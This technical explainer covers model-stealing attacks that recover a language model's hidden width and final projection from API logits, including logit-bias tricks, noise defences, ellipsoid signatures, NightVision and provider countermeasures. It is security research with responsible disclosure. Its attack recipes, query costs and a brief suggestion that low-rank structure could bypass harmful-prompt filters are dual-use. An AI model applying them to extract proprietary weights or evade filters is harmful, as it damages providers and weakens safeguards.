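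Suppose h = 3 and LayerNorm's centred vectors include (1, 0, −1), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Each vector's entries add up to zero. If the learned shift is (0, 0, 3), the final projection receives (1, 0, 2), (−1, 1, 3) and (0, −1, 4), which are linearly independent. But when the observer subtracts one of these vectors from the others, the shift cancels and each difference's entries add up to zero. The differences therefore span only two dimensions, however many prompts the observer uses.

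The observer can't subtract hidden vectors, but subtracting the logits has the same effect:

W g(p₁) − W g(p₀) = W(g(p₁) − g(p₀))

They therefore compute the singular values twice, once for the centred logits and once after subtracting one prompt's logits from all the others. The number of large singular values falls by one if the model uses LayerNorm and stays the same if it uses RMSNorm.

Carlini and colleagues found the expected drop for GPT-2 XL and Pythia-12B, which use LayerNorm, and no drop for LLaMA-7B, which uses RMSNorm. The LLaMA result was not a complete test, because open models with RMSNorm have no learned shifts for the subtraction to remove. So they also tested Gopher-7B, a Google DeepMind model that has both RMSNorm and learned shifts, and again found no drop. They did find the drop for OpenAI's ada and babbage, which indicated that both use LayerNorm. They could not test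 gpt-3.5-turbo because they had already deleted its data for security reasons.

Detecting a single missing direction is harder than finding the main gap. The test always worked in 32-bit arithmetic, but for models running at lower precision, it required subtracting the average logits over all prompts instead of one prompt's logits.

### Rounded weights and noisy logits

Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on LLaMA-7B with 16-, 8- and 4-bit weights to test whether using fewer bits would disrupt it. All three versions gave the same width with the same number of prompts.

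The rank argument predicts this. Rounding the weights changes W slightly, but W still has h columns. If the toy model's column had originally been (3.2, 1.9, −2.1), rounding it to (3, 2, −2) would have changed the direction of the line the logits lie on, but they would still lie on a line. Rounding earlier layers changes the hidden vectors but not their number of entries.

Errors that arise after the multiplication by W are different, because they can push the logits out of the h-dimensional space. If every logit has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the errors alone produce singular values of up to about

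σ(√l + √n)

for l tokens and n prompts. With σ = 0.002, 32,000 tokens and 8,192 prompts, this is about 0.54. The gap remains visible as long as the model's own weakest singular value is clearly larger.

In Khilar's toy model with a width of 64, increasing the noise shrank the gap proportionally. The ratio at the gap was about 24,800 with noise of 0.0001, 248 with noise of 0.01 and 2.56 with noise of 1. The attack found the right width every time, even when the noise was as large as the logits. It is likely to be less robust on real models, because some of their directions can be very weak, as in GPT-2 Small. Even so, a provider would have to add a lot of noise to hide the width, which would make users' probabilities less accurate.

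### Faking a larger width

A provider can mislead the observer without retraining the model. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding k columns to W that are perpendicular to the existing ones, and adding k random numbers to the hidden vector for each query. If V contains the new columns and r the random numbers, the logits become

W g(p) + Vr

and their matrix has rank h + k. The provider makes the new columns small enough to have little effect on the predictions, but large enough for their singular values to look real. In a demonstration, the researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

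If the random numbers are new for every query, the disguise has the same weakness as masks from a small stored table. Sending the same prompt twice and subtracting the logits leaves only V(r₁ − r₂). A matrix of many such differences would have rank k, here about 256, and subtracting this from 1,024 would give the real width. The provider could prevent this by calculating the random numbers from the prompt, so that repeating a prompt gives the same logits.

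Making the model look narrower is harder, because the provider would have to remove directions that affect its predictions. A more thorough defence would remove the bottleneck. Carlini and colleagues describe replacing the final projection with two layers with a nonlinearity between them, where the middle vector has more entries than the vocabulary has tokens. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, however, the last matrix would need more than 10 billion weights. Finlayson and colleagues point to architectures without a bottleneck. A model that predicts text byte by byte is one example. It has only 256 possible outputs, so its logits can't reveal a width of several thousand.

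### What width says about model size

The width is one of several numbers that determine how many parameters a model has. In LLaMA-7B, which has a width of 4,096, each block contains about 202 million weights, and the 32 blocks together contain about 6.5 billion. Doubling the number of blocks would double this total without changing the width.

A mixture-of-experts model can differ even more, because each block has several alternative feed-forward networks and uses only some of them for each token. With eight networks per block, a model otherwise identical to LLaMA-7B would have about 37 billion weights in its blocks, but its logits would have the same rank.

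Width still narrows the range of likely parameter counts, because models that are unusually wide or narrow for their size often perform worse. Finlayson and colleagues note that most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters. They conclude that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many for each token, but might have many more in total. This assumes that their guess about the width is right and that OpenAI followed common proportions. Those proportions vary even among open models. GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B have about the same number of parameters, but their widths are 1,600 and 2,048.

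Ellis and colleagues therefore measured response times as well as logits to estimate a model's depth and total size. For an ordinary customer, the width may be more useful for detecting changes. If the width changes while the model's name stays the same, the provider has almost certainly replaced the model.

### When the logits span more than the content

The rank of the logits can also overstate how much the hidden vectors vary. Khilar's toy network has a width of 64, and its outputs lie on a curved set and depend on 8 independent quantities. The attack gives a width of 40, with a clean gap and no sign of anything unusual.

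Khilar found the smaller number by comparing neighbouring hidden vectors, which the observer can recover up to a change of basis. A small piece of a curved set is nearly flat, so the singular values of the differences between neighbouring vectors show how many dimensions the set has. In a comparison model without the nonlinear block, this estimate was 62, and the vectors spanned 64 dimensions. Normalization accounts for some of that difference because fixing the vectors' length removes one degree of freedom. A large difference between the two numbers is evidence of a narrow, nonlinear step earlier in the model.

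This would be harder to do with a real language model. Khilar could generate as many nearby inputs as needed, but prompts are made of whole tokens, and changing one token can change the hidden vector a lot.

### Low rank across whole sequences

The rank argument covers only the next token. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Golowich, Liu and Shetty asked whether something similar holds for longer continuations. They built a matrix with one row for each of many opening texts, called histories, and one column for each pair of a continuation, called a future, and a possible next token. Each entry is the centred logit of that token after the history followed by the future.

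A small hidden width does not force this larger matrix to have low rank. In the toy model, the centred logits after any text are some number times (2, 1, −3). Suppose this number is 1 when history A precedes future X or history B precedes future Y, and 0 for the other two combinations. The two rows are then

A: (2, 1, −3, 0, 0, 0)
B: (0, 0, 0, 2, 1, −3)

and the rank is 2, although the hidden width is 1. With 10,000 histories and futures, the rank could be as high as 10,000.

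Golowich and colleagues tested versions of OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba, using up to about 10,000 histories and futures and the 50 most likely tokens for each future. The singular values declined gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α), and showed no sharp drop like the one that reveals the hidden width. The exponent α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7B and also slightly above 0.5 for most of the other trained models, but about 0.374 for an untrained OLMo-1B.

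For values above 0.5, a matrix of some fixed rank can approximate the full matrix to any chosen accuracy, however many histories and futures there are, while for values below 0.5 the necessary rank grows with the size of the matrix. The value here, 0.536, is only just above that threshold. If the pattern continued indefinitely, the relative error of the best rank-r approximation would fall roughly as r^(−0.036), so halving the error would require a rank more than 200 million times higher.

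Comparing predictions gives better evidence that low-rank approximations are useful. Golowich and colleagues converted the approximated logits to probabilities and measured how far these were from the model's original probabilities. The error fell steadily as they raised the rank from 5 to 500, and the pattern was similar for matrices of different sizes.

Golowich and colleagues also used the structure to generate text. They expressed a target prompt as a weighted combination of other histories, then applied the same weights to the model's logits for those histories to choose each new token. Even when the other histories were random sequences of tokens, most of the 15-token continuations clearly drew on information from the target prompt. The researchers suggest that an attacker might use this to get around filters that block harmful prompts, but they did not demonstrate such an attack. To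 calculate the weights, they still had to send the model the target prompt, followed by various futures. They expect that an attacker could calculate the weights on a different model instead, because the relationships between histories were similar across the trained models they compared.

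## Recovering the final projection and what stays undetermined

The singular value decomposition that reveals a model's hidden width also gives its final projection, but in an unknown basis. As before, Q = WH, where the columns of Q are the logit vectors for n prompts, W is the l × h final projection, and the columns of H are the hidden vectors. With only the h nonzero singular values kept, the SVD is

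Q = UΣVᵀ

where U has l rows and h columns, Σ is an h × h diagonal matrix, and V has n rows and h columns. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors, so VᵀV = I. Multiplying both expressions for Q by V gives

UΣ = QV = WHV = WG

with G = HV. The observer can compute UΣ from the logits alone. G is an h × h matrix, and it is invertible because UΣ and W both have rank h. The observer therefore knows W up to an invertible matrix.

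Any h linearly independent logit vectors, placed side by side, also equal W times an invertible matrix, so the SVD isn't necessary. But it lets the observer use more prompts, which reduces the effect of rounding errors. If the API returns log-probabilities, the observer first subtracts each vector's mean, then recovers W with the mean of each column subtracted. These column means don't affect the probabilities.

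### A model with two hidden numbers

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of 2, and its hidden vectors for three prompts are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With the final projection below, its logits are (2, 0, −2), (0, 1, −1) and (1.2, 0.8, −2).

| Token | Row of W | Row of UΣ |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 0) | (2.21, 0.74) |
| Second | (0, 1) | (0.77, −1.02) |
| Third | (−2, −1) | (−2.99, 0.28) |

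G has the rows (1.106, 0.369) and (0.774, −1.020), and multiplying each row of W by G gives the last column. The recovered rows also distort the relations between tokens. For example, the first two rows of W are perpendicular, but the first two rows of UΣ are not.

### Why the outputs cannot fix the basis

For any invertible G,

(WG)(G⁻¹g) = Wg

A model with the final projection WG would therefore return the same logits as the original if its earlier layers produced G⁻¹g instead of g. Carlini and colleagues proved that the earlier layers can be changed to do this. If the layer before the projection is linear, multiplying its weights and bias by G⁻¹ is enough.

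In a transformer, the change has to be applied throughout the residual stream. Ignoring normalization for now, we multiply everything that enters the stream by G⁻¹ and adjust every matrix that receives the stream to multiply by G first. G and G⁻¹ cancel at the entrance to each block, so every block computes what it did before. The original and changed models therefore give the same output for every prompt, and no number of queries can distinguish them.

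Activation pairs remove this freedom because the observer has H as well as Q. If H has rank h, only one W satisfies WH = Q. A model with the projection WG would need the input G⁻¹g to produce the same logits, but the observer has recorded g. In the example, an observer who knows that the first two hidden vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) can read the columns of W from the first two logit vectors.

### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

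Nearly all language models normalize the hidden vector just before the final projection, which rules out most choices of G. RMSNorm gives every vector the same length before it applies its learned scales. If we merge the scales and the common length into W, the hidden vectors all lie on the unit sphere.

Halving the first column of W in the example and doubling the first entry of each hidden vector leaves the logits the same. The hidden vectors become (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1.2, 0.8), with lengths 2, 1 and about 1.44. A model that normalizes its hidden vectors to a fixed length can't produce these. The only changes of basis that keep every vector's length are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the space.

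Carlini and colleagues showed that the earlier layers can still compensate for an orthogonal matrix applied to the final projection. Normalizing a rotated vector gives the same result as rotating the normalized vector, so the rotation passes through each normalization step and the matrices after that step can undo it. With LayerNorm, the orthogonal matrix must also map the vector (1, 1, …, 1) to itself or its negative to avoid interfering with the centring.

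To use the constraint, the observer starts from the fact that a linear map turns a sphere into an ellipsoid. Let x = Uᵀz be the coordinates of a logit vector within the h-dimensional subspace. If the normalization has no learned shift, every x satisfies

xᵀAx = 1

for one symmetric h × h matrix A. This equation is quadratic in x but linear in the entries of A, so the observer can solve for A with the same methods as for a layer's weights.

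In the example, the first two logits can serve as coordinates. The ellipse is az₁² + 2bz₁z₂ + cz₂² = 1, and the three prompts give

4a = 1
c = 1
1.44a + 1.92b + 0.64c = 1

so a = 1/4, b = 0 and c = 1. The observer then factors A as MᵀM and obtains

W = UM⁻¹O

where O is an unknown orthogonal matrix. (With the first two logits as coordinates, the matrix that restores the third logit takes the place of U.) One possible answer is the true W, but a quarter turn gives the rows (0, 2), (−1, 0) and (1, −2), which produce exactly the same ellipse.

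A is symmetric, so it has h(h + 1)/2 unknowns, or 8,390,656 at a width of h = 4,096. A learned shift moves the centre of the ellipsoid and adds another h unknowns, for a total of 8,394,752. Each prompt supplies one equation, so finding A takes about 8.4 million prompts with or without the shift, while finding WG takes only about 4,096.

Fitting the ellipsoid removes only about half of the ambiguity. It narrows G from a general matrix, with 16,777,216 free numbers at this width, to an orthogonal matrix, with 8,386,560. Khilar notes that no statistic of the logits can reduce this further, because rotating the hidden vectors and the projection together leaves every logit unchanged. In a noiseless toy model with a width of 64, the fit recovered W up to a rotation with an error of 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

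An observer cannot guess the rotation by assuming that training tends toward a particular basis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) trained five copies of a 104,000-parameter model from different starting points. Without rotation, one copy's activations predicted another's worse than a constant would have. With the best rotation, they explained 96.5 to 98.7% of the variance, and these rotations were about as far from the identity as random ones.

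### What fitting the ellipsoid costs

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates the cost of collecting enough outputs at OpenAI's prices on 16 September 2025.

| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Estimated API cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (their upper estimate) | 10,813,574 | $150,699 |
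| Llama-3-70B, priced like gpt-4-turbo | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 |

The output counts assume LayerNorm, which reduces the ellipsoid's dimension by one. Llama 3 uses RMSNorm, so it would need slightly more outputs. The last price is hypothetical because anyone can download Llama's weights.

The number of outputs the attacker needs grows with the square of the width h, but the price of collecting them grows faster than the cube. If the API shows only a few log-probabilities at a time, each output takes a number of queries proportional to h, so the total number of queries grows with the cube. Once the outputs outnumber the vocabulary, the attacker also runs out of one-token prompts and has to pay for longer ones.

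Even with all the data, the attacker would have to solve about h²/2 equations in as many unknowns. Standard methods take time proportional to h⁶, so doubling the width h multiplies the time by 64. At a width of 4,096, the coefficients alone would fill about 560 terabytes in 64-bit arithmetic. Finlayson and colleagues timed the fit in 8 to 256 dimensions on 64 processor cores and extrapolated that it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model. They warn that such a long extrapolation is only rough. Faster algorithms might exist, but just reading all the coefficients would take time proportional to h⁴.

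The method does work on small models. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipsoid of a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64, with predicted values close to the true ones. The main difficulty was a small constant that normalization adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It makes the hidden vectors slightly too short, so the logits lie just inside the ellipsoid, and an ordinary least-squares fit can return a surface that isn't an ellipsoid. They therefore used an algorithm that allows only ellipsoids. This algorithm slightly underestimated the stretching, as expected with vectors that are too short.

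### The ellipsoid as a signature

Finlayson and colleagues propose using the difficulty of this calculation to verify where an output came from. Someone who knows a model's ellipsoid can check whether a vector of log-probabilities lies on it. The researchers tested this check on outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-OSS, after moving each output into the other models' subspaces so that only the ellipsoids could distinguish them. Each output lay closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it.

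Anyone who has WG can easily produce vectors in the subspace, but forging a point on the ellipsoid seems to require the ellipsoid itself. In the example, the logits (2, 0) and (0, 1) determine a and c, but b could be anything between −1/2 and 1/2, so the forger can be sure only of those two points and their negatives. Finlayson and colleagues can't rule out a shortcut, and the difficulty grows only polynomially with the width, far more slowly than cryptographers normally require.

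In one suggested application, a legal dispute, a provider would give its ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could then check whether a harmful output came from the provider's model. A forger could still assemble a false text from genuine outputs saved earlier, since each vector would pass the test on its own, so the third party would also have to check that each vector fits the preceding text. The system also needs log-probabilities, which few commercial APIs return.

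### Measured accuracy

Carlini and colleagues recovered W only up to G. To measure their accuracy, they used the true weights to find the h × h matrix that best aligned the recovered projection with the real one, then computed the root-mean-square difference that remained.

| Model | Error after alignment | API cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | – |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
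| Pythia-6.9B | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| LLaMA-7B | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| LLaMA-65B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| OpenAI ada | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | $4 |
| OpenAI babbage | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | $12 |

For comparison, a randomly initialized model differed from the real weights by 2 × 10⁻². The errors on the open models are about 0.15% to 3% of that.

The alignment's h² adjustable numbers don't explain the small errors, because the alignment can only combine h columns, while W has l rows. Of the six open models, LLaMA-65B allows the alignment the most freedom, with a width of 8,192 and 32,000 tokens. Even there, aligning a random matrix would reduce the error by only about 14%, so the recovered subspaces must be very close to the true ones. An attacker can't perform this alignment, because it requires the weights they are trying to find.

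Recovering the projection takes more queries than measuring the width because the attacker needs the logits of every token, whereas slightly more than h of them are enough to measure the width. For ada, this raised the number of queries from under 2 million to under 20 million. Carlini and colleagues chose not to extract the projections of babbage-002 and two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, to protect the weights. They estimated that extraction would have cost about $12 for babbage-002, and $2,000 and $8,000 for the two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo.

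### Noise on the logits

Noise affects the recovered matrix much more than the recovered width. In Khilar's toy model, the width could be recovered at every noise level, but the error in the recovered W, measured after rotating it to align with the true W, grew with the noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Error in W |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0000030 |
| 0.001 | 0.000032 |
| 0.01 | 0.00030 |
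| 0.1 | 0.0029 |
| 1 | 0.036 |

The error was about 3% of the noise at every noise level, so a provider can make the copy less accurate only by making its own logits less accurate too.

Carlini and colleagues tested the same defence on GPT-2, ada and babbage. Repeating a prompt produced the same noise, so an attacker would have to average it out over different prompts. For ada and babbage, they compared the noisy result with their own noiseless extraction, so those tests measure only the error that the noise added. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed further defences against the attack.

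### Could quantized weights fix the basis?

Carlini and colleagues suggest that rounding might resolve the ambiguity. If the provider stores W with 4 or 8 bits per weight, all its entries lie on a coarse grid, and most choices of G would move them off it. An attacker could search for the matrix that puts every recovered entry back on the grid.

The grid can't determine W completely. Swapping two columns of W or changing the sign of one leaves the entries on a symmetric grid, and the earlier layers can compensate for both changes. These changes are harmless because they only renumber the hidden entries and flip some signs. Other combinations of columns also give whole numbers, which is a more serious problem. In the example, adding the second column to the first gives (2, 1, −3), which is as acceptable as (2, 0, −2). With tens of thousands of tokens, most such sums would exceed the permitted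 range somewhere, so the true columns should be identifiable by their small entries.

Carlini and colleagues note that finding them is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently, and that similar problems are the basis of a class of encryption systems. Particular cases may still be easy. The attacker would also need precise estimates. If the grid step were 0.00063, as in the earlier 8-bit example, the errors for the Pythia and LLaMA models would be well below half a step, but those for ada and babbage would not.

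The coarse grid may not exist in practice. Finlayson and colleagues observe that providers who quantize a model generally leave the final projection at higher precision.

### Uses of the recovered layer

The attacker can use the layer without knowing the basis. For a new prompt, they can solve for G⁻¹g from any h suitable logits, then multiply by WG to compute the rest. For babbage-002, with 101,281 tokens and a width of 1,536, this reduces the number of logits needed per prompt by a factor of about 66. Finlayson and colleagues rely on the same saving in their cost estimates.

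The vector G⁻¹g is also a compact record of the model's full prediction. *Building Telecom Language Models with RSOD* (2026) uses this legitimately to train a student model that already has the teacher model's final projection. For each token, the teacher sends a hidden vector instead of 128,256 logits. Over 50 generated tokens, the rebuilt logits had a mean error of about 0.000007 and always gave the same most likely token as the originals. A copied projection WG would work the same way, since (WG)(G⁻¹g) = Wg.

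Attackers could also extract the layer before and after using a provider's fine-tuning service, as Carlini and colleagues suggest, to check whether it changed. If the columns of the two recovered matrices span the same subspace, the service probably didn't change the projection. This comparison doesn't depend on G. To measure how similar two tokens' rows are, however, the attacker would first have to fit the ellipsoid, because a general G changes the angles between rows.

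Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, though they thought it might strengthen other attacks.

### A clone trained on top of the stolen layer

Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025), in *Clone What You Can't Steal*, tried to build a whole model around a recovered projection. Their target was distilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2 with six blocks and 81 million parameters. They recovered the projection with fewer than 10,000 queries, froze it, and trained new transformer blocks on public text to match the target's probabilities (distillation). The whole process took less than 24 GPU-hours.

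| Model | Blocks | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Increase over target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 6 | 1,826 | – |
| Clone | 4 | 2,013 | 10.3% |
| Clone | 6 | 1,959 | 7.3% |
| Clone | 7 | 1,922 | 5.3% |

The small increases are weak evidence of a good copy, because the target's own perplexity is extremely high. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 21 in Li and colleagues' test on Wikipedia text. The tests may have used an unusual setup, but coming within 7% of a model that predicts this badly doesn't show that a clone can write usable text.

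The experiment also doesn't show how much the stolen layer helped, because Gharami and colleagues compared clones of different depths only with each other, not with a clone that learned its own projection from the same data. Freezing WG could even make the clone worse, because it would have to produce the vectors G⁻¹g. These lie on an ellipsoid, while the clone's normalization puts vectors on a sphere and stretches them only along the coordinate axes. A trainable h × h matrix before the frozen layer would remove this restriction.

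The method assumes that the API returns at least h + 1 logits per query, without rounding or noise. Commercial APIs normally return much less.

### Why the method stops at one layer

An attacker who has recovered the final projection, W, knows the last hidden vector for every prompt, up to a change of basis. The rank argument doesn't help recover the layer below from these vectors. It works on W because W turns a short vector into a long one. The last feed-forward matrix shortens its input, for example from 11,008 dimensions to 4,096. Its outputs can fill all 4,096 dimensions, so the attacker learns nothing about the matrix from their rank. The residual stream also adds the results of earlier blocks to these outputs, and normalization then discards the length of the sum.

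Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way past the nonlinearities. Khilar argues that some of the missing information isn't in the outputs. The attacker can't determine the weights for input directions that never occur, or how many channels a feed-forward block has. Adding two channels with identical input weights and opposite output weights doesn't change the block's output, because their contributions cancel. Khilar's analysis is stricter than the real situation in one respect, since it assumes that the attacker sees the set of hidden vectors but not which input produced each one, whereas an API customer knows the prompts.

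Recovery can still be possible when a block contains a nonlinearity. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked feed-forward blocks in small image transformers by choosing each block's input vectors and reading its raw outputs. Like Shi and Fu, they estimated the block's second derivatives from small changes to the input. Each second-derivative matrix is a different weighted sum of the same components, one per hidden channel, so comparing several matrices reveals the directions of the first layer's weights, up to sign and order.

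With 8,193 queries, the recovered directions had an average cosine similarity to the true ones of 0.92 for blocks with GELU and 0.94 for blocks with SiLU, where 1 is a perfect match. Hasan and Vassilev then kept these directions fixed and fitted the block's remaining parameters. Classifiers using the substitute block assigned the same label as the originals on more than 92% of images.

An API customer cannot carry out this attack because prompts made of whole tokens can't supply the closely spaced input vectors it requires. The attack needs 2h² + 1 of these vectors, or about 33.6 million when the width h is 4,096.

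## Getting logits through restricted interfaces

Commercial APIs do not return whole logit vectors. When Carlini and colleagues attacked OpenAI's models, the API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position, so they had to reconstruct the other logits before computing singular values. They did this with the logit bias, a setting that lets a user add a number to the logit of a chosen token.

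### Comparing each token with a reference

A large bias pushes an unlikely token into the top five, where the API reveals its log-probability. But the bias also changes the softmax denominator, which affects every log-probability in the response. To remove the denominator, the attacker compares the token with a reference token R, usually the model's first choice, which stays in the top five without any bias. If the API returns y_i for token i with bias B, and y_R for the reference token in the same response, then

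z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

The denominator is the same in both log-probabilities, so it cancels.

In the toy model with logits (3, 2, −2), an API that shows two log-probabilities hides the third token unless a bias is added. Adding 10 to the third logit makes the logits (3, 2, 8), and the API returns about −0.009 for the third token and −5.009 for the first. The formula gives −0.009 + 5.009 − 10 = −5, which is the true difference between −2 and 3. The attacker learns every logit relative to the reference token this way, and centring removes the remaining unknown constant.

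With five log-probabilities per response, each query gives four new logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Doing without the reference token can recover five logits per query, but Finlayson and colleagues found this numerically unstable. The five biased tokens then have nearly all the probability, and the information about the denominator is in a remainder so small that rounding destroys it.

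OpenAI's API also returned different outputs for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. Finlayson and colleagues left two tokens unbiased in each query and used the gap between their log-probabilities to identify which copy had produced each output. With four copies, this raises the number of queries per prompt from 25,000 to about 133,000.

Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of billed tokens per logit by making the model repeat a token. They gave that token a bias large enough to force the repetition, and gave four others a slightly smaller bias that kept their log probabilities in the API's output. Each repetition lengthens the text, so it acts as a new prompt and gives four more logits. A query to gpt-3.5-turbo had seven tokens of overhead, so a one-token prompt with a one-token answer used nine tokens, or 2.25 per logit. Generating ten tokens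 instead would have reduced this to 0.45 per logit.

### Queries and precision

Carlini and colleagues also developed methods for stricter APIs and measured how closely the recovered logits matched the true ones. Each extra bit of precision halves the error.

| What the API returns | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities | Four tokens and a reference | 0.25 | 23.0 |
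| Five log-probabilities | Five tokens, no reference | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| One log-probability | Biases of 0 or −1 only | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Only the chosen token | Binary search, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Only the chosen token | "Hyperrectangle" search | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| Only the chosen token | "One-of-n" search | 3.7 | 18.0 |

If the interface returns only the top token's log-probability, the attacker can measure another token by lowering that token's logit by 1 and observing how much the top token's probability rises. In the toy model, lowering the third token's logit raises the top token's probability from 72.75% to 72.97%, which implies that the third token's probability was 0.49%. For a very unlikely token the change is tiny, so the estimate is imprecise.

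An attacker who sees no log-probabilities can still find the gaps between logits by raising a token's bias until the model outputs that token. In the toy model, the third token becomes the output once its bias exceeds 5, which is the gap between its logit and the first token's. Searching for several tokens' gaps at once is much faster, and Carlini and colleagues calculated that their best method was within a factor of two of the optimum. That method needs about 15 times as many queries as the five-log-probability method, and its errors are 32 times as large.

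### What Google and OpenAI changed

Carlini and colleagues had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited requests that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities, which made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so the attack did not work on its models.

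Google also capped how many requests per day could return log-probabilities, at least for some models. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Gemini 1.5 Flash reported reaching the cap after three calls.

### What the main APIs expose in late 2026

OpenAI still documents both settings. According to *Create chat completion*, users can set biases from −100 to 100 and request log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, though support varies by model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers should remove log-probability and temperature settings from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". Its two strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not allow "none". The guide does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 models.

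Google Cloud also still documents log-probabilities, and LangChain, a software library for building on such APIs, lists a limit of 20 tokens per position for Gemini. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why the newest models returned none and was told that this was intended for all 3.X models.

| Models | Log-probabilities per position |
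|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20, with reasoning effort "none" |
| Gemini 3.X | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 20 |

The slower attacks need only a logit bias, but neither OpenAI page lists the models that accept one. In a user's test in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, an earlier model, gpt-5-chat-latest, accepted a logit bias but rejected requests for log-probabilities.

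OpenAI may have had other reasons for withholding log-probabilities. The only explanation in the error message that users quote in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* is that reasoning models do not support them. Some other hosts still offer everything the 2024 attack needed. For example, the Weights & Biases chat API lists logit bias and top log-probabilities among its settings.

### NightVision's common set

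In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues showed that the width can leak even without a logit bias. Their attack, NightVision, assumes that the API returns only the log-probability of the token the model has just generated.

The attacker sends each prompt many times and records each new token with its log-probability. Different prompts produce different tokens, but computing singular values requires a matrix with no missing entries. NightVision therefore looks for a set of tokens that the model has generated at least once for every prompt the attack keeps.

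Suppose the model has generated tokens 1, 3, 4 and 7 for prompt A, tokens 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 for prompt B, and tokens 1, 4 and 5 for prompt C. Only tokens 1 and 4 are common to all three prompts. Without prompt C, the common tokens are 1, 3, 4 and 7. NightVision repeatedly drops the prompt or token with the largest share of missing entries until the matrix is complete. The remaining matrix must have at least h prompts and h tokens to reveal a width of h.

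The attack works best when the model's predictions are spread over many tokens. Ellis and colleagues therefore used a temperature of 2, which halves the logits before the softmax, and searched for five-character nonsense prompts made from emoji, Braille, Arabic script and similar sources. For one such prompt, the 100 most likely tokens had 68% of the probability at the normal temperature and 14% at a temperature of 2. For a prompt with a more predictable continuation, the shares were 95% and 34%.

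Even so, the attack needs a huge number of samples. If a token has a probability of 1 in 100,000 for each of 20,000 prompts, then after 300,000 samples per prompt it will still not have appeared for about 5% of the prompts, or 1,000. After a million, it will be missing for about one prompt on average. Ellis and colleagues used 20,000 prompts and up to a million samples of each, or up to 20 billion samples in total. At 1,000 samples per second, collecting 20 billion would take almost eight months.

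### Estimating the width without a clear gap

The models in these tests ran in bfloat16, so the log-probabilities contained rounding errors. The singular values declined smoothly, without the sharp drop that shows the model's width when the logits are precise and complete.

NightVision squares the singular values and applies the arctangent function, which leaves small squared values almost unchanged and brings large ones close to π/2 (about 1.571), so that they form a plateau. Squared values of 10,000, 10 and 0.1 become 1.571, 1.471 and 0.0997. The method then finds two points on the slope below the plateau, takes the position of the sharpest bend between them as the width, and rounds up to a multiple of 128. For OLMo-3 7B, the two points were at 3,585 and 4,730, and the sharpest bend was very close to the true width of 4,096.

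The arctangent makes the estimate depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them all by 10 would not change their rank, but it would multiply the squared singular values by 100 and could move the bend. Ellis and colleagues chose the method's settings on a separate set of models before the main test, which gives some protection against tuning the settings to the answers.

They tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The average error in the width was 23%. The estimate was exact for 4 models and within 10% for 12. It could not be exact for the narrowest model, whose width is 576, because estimates are rounded to a multiple of 128.

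Mixture-of-experts models had an average error of 9%. The largest errors, from 49% to 64%, were for dense models in the Llama, Granite and Qwen families. Ellis and colleagues suggest that these models needed more samples. For Llama-3.1-8B, both landmarks were well below the true width even at the largest budget, so NightVision could only give a lower limit on the width.

### Depth and size from response times

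NightVision estimates a model's depth from how long the model takes to produce its first token after prompts of different lengths. For long prompts, this time grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks, the width and the square of the prompt's length. Ellis and colleagues measured the relationship on models of known size, then used the estimated width to solve for the number of blocks. They calculated the parameter count by assuming the proportions of a typical Llama-style model.

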